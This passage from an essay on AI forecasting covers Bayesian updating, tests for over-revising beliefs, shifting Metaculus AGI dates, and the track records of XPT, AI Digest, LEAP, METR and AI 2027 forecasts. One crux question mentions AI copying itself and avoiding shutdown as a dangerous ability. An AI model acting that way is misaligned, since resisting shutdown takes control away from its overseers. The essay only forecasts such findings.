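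If the groups had treated each other as peers, they would have moved much further. Equal weighting would have put everyone at about 13% under the linear pool, or about 2% under the geometric mean of odds. Instead, the two medians' odds differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and about 210 at the end.

Neither misunderstanding nor a simple disagreement about timelines seems to explain this. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

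The institute traces much of this disagreement to differences in broader outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Because these are differences in priors, the result is weak evidence that anyone updated badly and stronger evidence that discussion alone won't settle disagreements of this kind.

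### Questions that could close a gap

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

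Simple arithmetic shows why such questions are hard to find. In the earlier example, Nadia gave a 50% chance to AGI by 2030 and Tom gave 10%. Suppose an AI will soon attempt a difficult test, and both treat a pass as evidence for early AGI.

| | Chance of a pass | Forecast now | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Tom | 50% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| **Gap, if they expect the same result** | | **40 points** | **52 points** | **28 points** |
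| Nadia | 80% | 50% | 58% | 18% |
| Tom | 20% | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| **Gap, if they expect different results** | | **40 points** | **24 points** | **14 points** |

In the first case, the test matters a great deal to both people, yet the gap between them is still 40 points on average. In the second, the gap shrinks whatever the result, because one of them will be surprised. Evidence reliably moves two people's views closer only if they disagree about what the evidence will be. The institute makes a similar point, that if one question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, people would already disagree less.

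In the XPT, the most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well on 45 short-run indicators, so ordinary AI progress was unlikely to reconcile them. The dispute over whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 seems more likely to narrow, because one side will be surprised within about a year.

Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Updating on peers' opinions is sensible for each individual, but it can make a whole group slow to react to good evidence.

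### Changes a forecaster can see coming

People also revise their timelines when AI advances or fails to. As with Nadia's question to the expert, a Bayesian can't expect new evidence, on average, to raise or lower her probability for a fixed claim, such as AGI by 2035. She may still be able to predict the direction of her next revision.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already. Her median arrival date is then always 6.6 years away. The table shows her forecasts as years pass without AGI.

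| Start of | Median year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2032 | 65% |
| 2027 | 2033 | 61% |
| 2028 | 2034 | 57% |
| 2029 | 2035 | 52% |
| 2030 | 2036 | 47% |

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. Each year without AGI moves her median arrival date back by a year, so it stays about seven years away. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which requires her current probability to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. At the start of 2026, she gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. She sees a 90% chance that this figure will fall to 61% after a year without AGI, and a 10% chance that AGI will arrive that year and raise it to 100%. The weighted average is 65%. Bayes' rule does not require her median year to match its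 expected future value in this way.

A forecaster's median date for AGI can slip much faster if she is unsure of the yearly chance that it arrives. Suppose she gives equal odds to 20% a year and 2% a year. In 2026 her median is 2034. After five years without AGI, the lower rate is nearly three times as likely as the higher one, and her median is 2050. A reader who saw only the two dates might think she had overreacted, but the revision is what Bayes' rule requires.

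In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that people became more worried about AI each time a better model appeared, even if they had expected it. He had done this himself. He thought that his abstract beliefs had been reasonable but that his gut feelings had come to match them only when he could talk to the model. He advised imagining future evidence vividly enough to react to it in advance.

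The same check works for timelines. Suppose Tom gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035. He is 80% sure that next year's models will be impressive, and he says that if they are, he will raise his estimate to 40%. Those beliefs are inconsistent. Even if he dropped to zero after a disappointing year, the probability-weighted average of his two possible future estimates would be 32%, so his current estimate should be at least that high.

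Carlsmith also limits how far anyone should expect to move. A Bayesian can never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. One of his readers applied similar limits to people who waver. A Bayesian would give, in advance, less than a 0.5% chance of moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

Another reader objected that repeated revisions in one direction can be rational if the thing being forecast has a slow-moving component. The economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson have studied this for interest rates, where markets seem to make the same mistake year after year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is on a fast path. Each year has a 60% chance of being good for AI on the fast path and a 40% chance on the slow one, so each good year multiplies her odds on the fast path by 1.5. Four good years in a row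 raise her probability from 20% to 27%, 36%, 46% and then 56%. Someone who knows that AI was on the fast path will think every step was predictable, but the forecaster didn't know that, and at the start she gave four good years in a row only about a 5% chance.

The objection is right, and it makes Carlsmith's test harder for an outsider to apply. A series of revisions toward earlier dates shows that a forecaster's first estimate was too late, but not whether she then responded badly to the evidence. Tom's mistake was different because he could see it from his own beliefs at the time.

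### A test for changing one's mind too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test forecasters without knowing what evidence they saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the person is certain. For any Bayesian, whatever the evidence:

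expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. The next table applies this to a year of invented forecasts by Nadia.

| Nadia's chance of AGI by 2035 | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | | 0.160 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 0.240 |
| 25% | 0.023 | 0.188 |
| 45% | 0.040 | 0.248 |
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.160 |
| **Whole year** | **0.165** | **No reduction** |

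A Bayesian who starts at 20% should expect total movement of 0.16 by the time the question resolves. Nadia's forecast has moved slightly more than that in a year, and she is exactly as uncertain as when she began.

A single path of forecasts like Nadia's proves very little, even though it looks bad, because the evidence sometimes does point one way and then the other. Even under the tighter of two general limits that Augenblick and Rabin prove, an observer would need to see about 55 swings of 20 percentage points to reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that Nadia is a Bayesian.

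Less movement than expected in a single path does not prove that a forecaster has violated Bayes' rule. The forecaster with the constant 10% rate should expect movement of 0.23 by the end of 2035, but if AGI has not arrived by then, her probability will have drifted down in small steps, with total movement of only 0.05. The expected movement is higher because it also averages over paths in which AGI arrives suddenly and her probability jumps to 100%.

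The test becomes useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a lasting habit. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to produce the same pattern. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing the test.

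Nobody can yet run the test properly on AGI timelines. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement across all the paths is at least 3. A ten-point revision contributes 0.01, so the test would need 300 of them, made in response to separate events, but forecasters all react to the same model releases. A group that publishes only a median year can't be tested even in principle. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, could be likely for some Bayesian unless we know how uncertain she was. The hazard examples show that medians have a similar problem.

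*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they revise their timelines too much after each month's benchmark scores and too little after the rare finding that ought to change their whole outlook.

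### The fall in Metaculus's date

The best-known revision in AI forecasting is on Metaculus, where the median answer to a long-running question about when general AI will arrive has moved by decades.

| When | Median year for AGI | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2060 | 40 years |
| 2022, first half | 2057 | 35 years |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 years |
| 2023 | 2031 | About 8 years |
| Most of 2025 | 2032–33 | 7 to 8 years |
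| Early 2026 | 2031–33 | 5 to 7 years |

The 2020 figure comes from the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026), which gives 2031 for February 2026. Metaculus itself showed August 2032 at around the same time, and 80,000 Hours reported 2033. The sharpest fall is better documented. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the date had gone from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a single year. (The 2026 in its title belongs to an easier Metaculus question.)

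That fall could have been rational. If the community's forecast was log-normal with a standard deviation of 1, like Nadia's and Tom's, its probability of AGI by the end of 2035 rose from roughly 16% to 63%, which takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 9. By Carlsmith's limit, a Bayesian at 16% should have seen at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 63%. So either the community was surprised, as many people were by ChatGPT and GPT-4, or it had been too slow to update before, and we can't tell which from its forecast dates alone.

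AGI did not arrive in the three years after 2023. With no other news, the community's median forecast should have slipped to about 2034, as it does for a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard. Instead it stayed at 2031–33, so the median time remaining shrank. The community must have seen some evidence of faster progress that offset the delay.

The analysis so far treats Metaculus as a single forecaster, but the group of people forecasting there changes. About 1,800 people had forecast on the question by early 2026, and those who joined to forecast AGI just after ChatGPT appeared may already have expected it early. Suppose 100 members give an average chance of 20% to AGI by 2040, and 300 newcomers arrive who give 60%. The average rises to 50% although nobody has changed their mind. A reader who thinks the rise shows 400 people responding to new evidence will update far too much.

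### The same people, asked again

In 2023 and 2024, most people who had published at least two AGI dates by April 2026 moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved theirs later, as did the Metaculus median, and Todd was the only one in the comparison to move earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a date moved it earlier.

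This record is rough. Definitions of AGI differ between people and sometimes between one person's own forecasts, and some of the ranges are guesses. People may also be more likely to publish a second forecast if they have changed their minds. Still, these forecasters moved their timelines both earlier and later, which is mildly reassuring, because only ever moving earlier would suggest that they were always behind the evidence.

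One forecaster who compared these histories treated the others' recent shifts toward earlier dates as a reason to move his own date earlier. That makes sense if the others had evidence he hadn't counted, but not if he simply expected the trend to continue, because forecasters who can foresee their next revision should already have made it.

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in unusual detail. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of several reasons the project gives is that new models had kept up a fast trend on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that measure's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

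Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one year after seeing how good Claude Opus 4.6 was. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the change brings his date forward by about six months. Anyone can check the new trend data, but the lower requirement is closer to the gut reaction Carlsmith described, and it is harder to tell whether Kokotajlo should have made that change before he saw the model.

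LEAP gives the cleanest before-and-after comparison because it put the same question to the same people twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale rates credit cards a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average forecasts of those who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

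| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people are in both columns, so the differences come from participants changing their answers. The changes are modest for nine months in which AI improved quickly. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Some of these larger changes, in both directions, probably came from people answering a vague question slightly differently the second time.

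Nine months of events narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, whereas months of structured argument in the institute's earlier projects had narrowed disagreements very little. The comparison is loose, since a mild difference over AI's importance is easier to settle than a hundredfold difference over extinction. But the narrowing fits Bayesian updating, because the superforecasters had expected less of AI than the experts had, so the same news surprised them more.

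The largest recent revisions came in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's dates had hardly changed in August. Early in the year, Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arriving by the end of 2028. If he now gives 65% to its arrival before 2028, the top of the range the project reported, then by Carlsmith's limit he should have put the chance of such a large shift at no more than 42%. The shift is surprising, but it falls far short of showing that he updated badly.

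Mowshowitz's charge that many of November's new forecasts were overdue would be easier to judge if forecasters had said beforehand how they would respond to METR's findings. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028, and a 25% chance that METR would find Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. If that finding would raise her first estimate to 60%, any other finding has to lower it to 20%. Far more people announce the increase after a dramatic report than the decrease after a dull one. A forecaster who skips those small decreases will drift toward earlier dates even if she weighs every dramatic report correctly.

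## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

A forecaster can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be wrong, so it also matters how forecasts have compared with events. Forecasts that AGI would arrive by 1990 were wrong, but we can't yet tell whether a forecast of 2045 is right. Until AGI arrives, scoring forecasts by dates that have passed will always favour people who predicted later dates. Most of what we know about accuracy therefore comes from smaller questions, such as test scores and company revenue.

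### Early forecasts

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. All the dates that had already passed were wrong. Most forecasters gave a single date without a probability, so we can't tell whether someone who said 1990 was nearly certain or only thought it likely.

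Benaich's annual State of AI Report has a similar limitation, although its predictions are far more specific. Of the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on the forecaster's confidence. It would be perfect for someone who gave each prediction a 48% chance, but terrible for someone who was sure of them all. Benaich could also raise the rate by choosing safer predictions.

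A better early test began in 2019, when Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023) compared those answers with the community's forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checking where the true number for each question fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are well calibrated, the true number should fall below the 10th percentile a tenth of the time, below the median half the time, and so on.

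Taken together, the forecasts passed this test only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance.

The misses were often large. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Had the forecasts been well calibrated, only one in five of those outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile. On Metaculus, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. In this tournament, the community averaged 0.70 and scored below zero on about 30% of the questions. Its average on all the numerical questions on the site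 was 2.17.

Forecasts were no less accurate on questions that took about two years to resolve than on those that took a few months. Accuracy also did not improve with more forecasters, but every question had at least 25, and adding people may stop helping before that point.

Some of the questions were about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines didn't have the graphics chips that AI training depends on. The results therefore don't show that the community overestimated the growth of computing power for AI. Counts of new papers over six months may have reflected conference deadlines more than growth in the field. The benchmark result is more relevant to AI timelines, and later forecasters made the same mistake.

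### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Participants in the XPT, the persuasion tournament, made their forecasts between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the AI results that followed.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
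| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If each of these numbers is treated as the forecast probability of a result at least as good as the one that occurred, a calibrated forecaster's numbers would average about 50% over many questions. If the four results were also independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters did about once in 1,000 times, and as low as the experts did about once in 25.

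But the results weren't independent, because the same wave of language models produced all of them. If they instead counted as a single surprise, the opposite extreme from independence, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters one time in ten and as badly as the experts one time in four. Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress, but four closely related questions aren't enough evidence that either group is generally bad at forecasting it.

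The two groups were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which included some on weapons and climate technology. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

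Experts in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which helps explain why they were not more accurate overall. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median climate expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from climate experts.

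Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median had a slight and uncertain lead over the no-change rule but didn't beat trend extrapolation.

This comparison makes the rules look a little better than they are, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Trend extrapolation is harder to beat, and a forecaster who departs from a well-measured trend should probably have a specific reason.

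### One year ahead

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

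Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About half of the survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research. The table's last column shows the increase respondents predicted as a percentage of the actual increase, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of the increase predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
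| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open. Some respondents had answered before then, when the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, so the percentages in the last column are only a rough guide.

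Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts good overall, and they are much better than the XPT's. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close", but it looks somewhat worse now that Epoch AI has corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a single model on five of the seven problems, and other new models might have scored higher.

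The respondents' explanations show how the two largest errors arose. On Cybench, some people didn't extrapolate the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, many reasoned that companies were training hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and isn't sure why scores stopped near 81%. Faulty problems probably don't explain it, since 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model.

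Some well-known forecasters did well. Cotra came third and Wildeford 14th. Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. Kokotajlo did worst on the RE-Bench question, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as the others, so the respondents' short timelines don't seem to explain these results, even though people who expect rapid progress should be less surprised by it. The respondents also had an easier task than the XPT participants. They were forecasting one year ahead, and language models were already improving quickly on most of these tests, whereas the Olympiad result came almost three years after the XPT forecasts.

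### The first LEAP results

LEAP's experts have kept underestimating AI progress on benchmarks, even after seeing how earlier forecasts turned out. In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

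This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the best earlier models had solved just one each, and three between them. So GPT-5.2 solved two problems that none of them had solved.

Chance matters a lot with only 15 problems. A model that solves five might be able to solve anywhere from 15% to 58% of similar problems (95% interval). The website also changes its problems regularly, and LEAP's question is about the highest score on any set, so one lucky result can raise the answer permanently. The median expert was still too cautious, because a forecast for the highest score should allow for luck. A quarter of superforecasters, however, expected at least 60% by 2030.

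The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is based on much more data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 80% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the AI is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours.

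| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Even chance of reaching 8 hours by | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the experts' figure for the end of the year. The question covers all of 2026, so it hasn't resolved, but the longest horizon measured so far can't fall, and companies have released stronger models since May.

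The experts' forecast was low even compared with the trend. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months over the roughly eight months from the start of the survey to the end of the year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives METR's trend as one doubling every four months, which would have led to about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

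Together, the experts' two median answers also imply that progress would then slow sharply. Going from a horizon of 3.4 hours to one of 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings. If that took until 2030, the doubling time would rise from seven months to somewhere between 2.5 years and just over 3 years. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months.

Extrapolating time horizons can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fitted a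 trend to the easier range could overestimate later progress. This doesn't excuse the experts, because the horizon had already passed half an hour before they answered.

METR has also had to change its test. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A forecast of a time horizon now depends partly on which tasks METR uses and which models it has time to test.

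### A million-dollar problem

LEAP's panel disagreed widely about AI's chances of solving a Millennium Prize problem. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

In November 2026, about 14 years before that deadline, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

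A 60% forecast for something that then happened looks worse when we consider how early it happened than when we consider only the outcome. Suppose a panelist in September 2025 thought the chance of success was the same every year. The table shows what different forecasts for 2040 would imply about the chance of success by November 2026.

| Panelist | Chance by the end of 2040 | Implied chance by November 2026 |
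|---|---|---|
| At the edge of the most sceptical quarter | 30% | 3% |
| Median expert | 60% | 7% |
| At the edge of the most optimistic quarter | 81% | 12% |

Most panelists probably expected AI to improve over time, which would make success more likely in later years and the implied chance of early success even smaller. So even fairly optimistic experts would have been surprised.

One event can't show that 7% was the wrong probability. Events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, and people are more likely to discuss a forecast after a surprise. Still, this surprise was in the same direction as those on LiveCodeBench, METR's time horizon and, in the XPT, the Mathematical Olympiad. In each case, AI did unusually well at work whose results people or machines could check.

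### How AI 2027 has held up

Kokotajlo and his co-authors erred in the opposite direction in 2025 with *AI 2027*. The scenario contains enough dates and numbers to be graded, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured the pace of actual progress relative to it. A pace of 100% means events happen on the scenario's schedule, and 50% means they take twice as long.

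In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

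The average hides a wide range of results:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

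The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by less than a fifth of the expected amount and was still below 85% at the end of the year. OpenAI's valuation took six months to reach a level that it reaches in two months in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo are very unsure whether any company had done a much larger training run.

The accuracy of the scenario's time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central path from the model behind the scenario. But the originally published graph contained an error and showed faster growth, and actual growth was only 66% of that pace. Readers who relied on the published graph can reasonably judge the forecast by the lower figure.

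The overall figure also depends on how the grades are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged them by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They prefer the category average because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which would otherwise dominate the average. That is a sensible reason, but they are grading their own work.

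Later data raised the estimate to 75% by July, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. The scenario was least accurate on politics and public opinion. It describes the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and as far as the group could tell, that hadn't happened.

METR's report on Anthropic appeared in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the group had considered the speed-up of AI research one of the areas furthest behind the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. So forecasters who had overestimated AI progress in 2025 underestimated it over three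 months in 2026.

METR's figure is an estimate, not a settled outcome like a benchmark score, and the August forecasts would look much more accurate if the true value were at the low end of its range. Naam's evidence from real tasks inside OpenAI also points to slower progress than *AI 2027* implies. Progress may therefore be ahead of the scenario on the speed of research at one company and behind it on everyday work at another, a difference that a single percentage for the scenario's pace can't show.

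### Benchmarks, revenue and wider effects

Forecasters' errors have depended on what they were forecasting.

| Kind of question | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and mathematics | Metaculus from 2019, XPT, LEAP | Most of AI Digest's survey | SWE-bench Verified in AI Digest's survey and *AI 2027* |
| Revenue | AI Digest's survey | *AI 2027* | |
| Public concern | | | AI Digest's survey, *AI 2027* |

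Benchmarks have been easiest to forecast over short periods, when people could see a recent score and a trend. Forecasts for several years ahead have usually been too low, partly, perhaps, because a small error in an exponential growth rate becomes a large error after a few years. Suppose a forecaster expects an ability to double every seven months, but it doubles every four. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after a year and by a factor of 14 after three years.

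The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025. The true figure was $30.4 billion, so the error was surprisingly large for a forecast one year ahead. Respondents may have confused annualised revenue, which is the current rate of income expressed per year, with the total for 2025. Epoch AI doubts this, because only two of the 33 respondents who explained their reasoning were clearly thinking of the full-year total.

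A better explanation is that the forecasts were too low partly because the survey used old data, but mostly because respondents expected too little growth. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct starting point would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

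This fits poorly with the common view that AI improves quickly on tests but becomes useful slowly. The respondents expected rapid progress and predicted the benchmarks well, but still underestimated revenue by almost half. *AI 2027* did better on revenue, though it was predicting only one company's income, and that company's valuation lagged behind the forecast.

Forecasters overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. AI Digest asked them what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected the share to rise from about 0.4% in 2024 to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. Some who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge of public attention. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also made their largest error on public concern. They now wonder whether they chose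 a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago, even though few people call it the country's biggest problem.

AI Digest's respondents had mixed results when forecasting whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas.

| Area | Median probability of a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Raised |
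| Model autonomy | 65% | Raised |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Raised |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.258 on the three questions whose answers are known, very slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to judge anybody's skill. The large miss was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many respondents correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of weapon, but didn't expect it to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

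The answer to the persuasion question depended on a decision within OpenAI as well as on what AI could do, which made it harder to forecast. Most of AI's wider effects also depend on the choices of companies, governments and voters, and there is often no long series of past data to extrapolate. Epoch AI recommends collecting more such data, which would probably help more with forecasting adoption and income than with forecasting political reactions.

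Forecasters have hardly any record of predicting how well AI will do on tasks that require judgement. Organisers of forecasting tournaments mostly avoid questions about such tasks because the answers are hard to grade, so the forecasters with the best records have earned them largely by predicting performance on tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

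## How much weight does a track record earn?

Bayes' rule gives an exact way to turn a forecasting record into a weight. Suppose Nadia gave a 40% chance to something that then happened, and Tom gave it 10%. A listener who had trusted them equally should now trust Nadia four times as much, because the ratio of the two probabilities is a Bayes factor between the forecasters. With more questions, she multiplies the ratios:

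new odds on Nadia over Tom = old odds × (Nadia's probability for the first outcome ÷ Tom's) × (the same for the second outcome) × …

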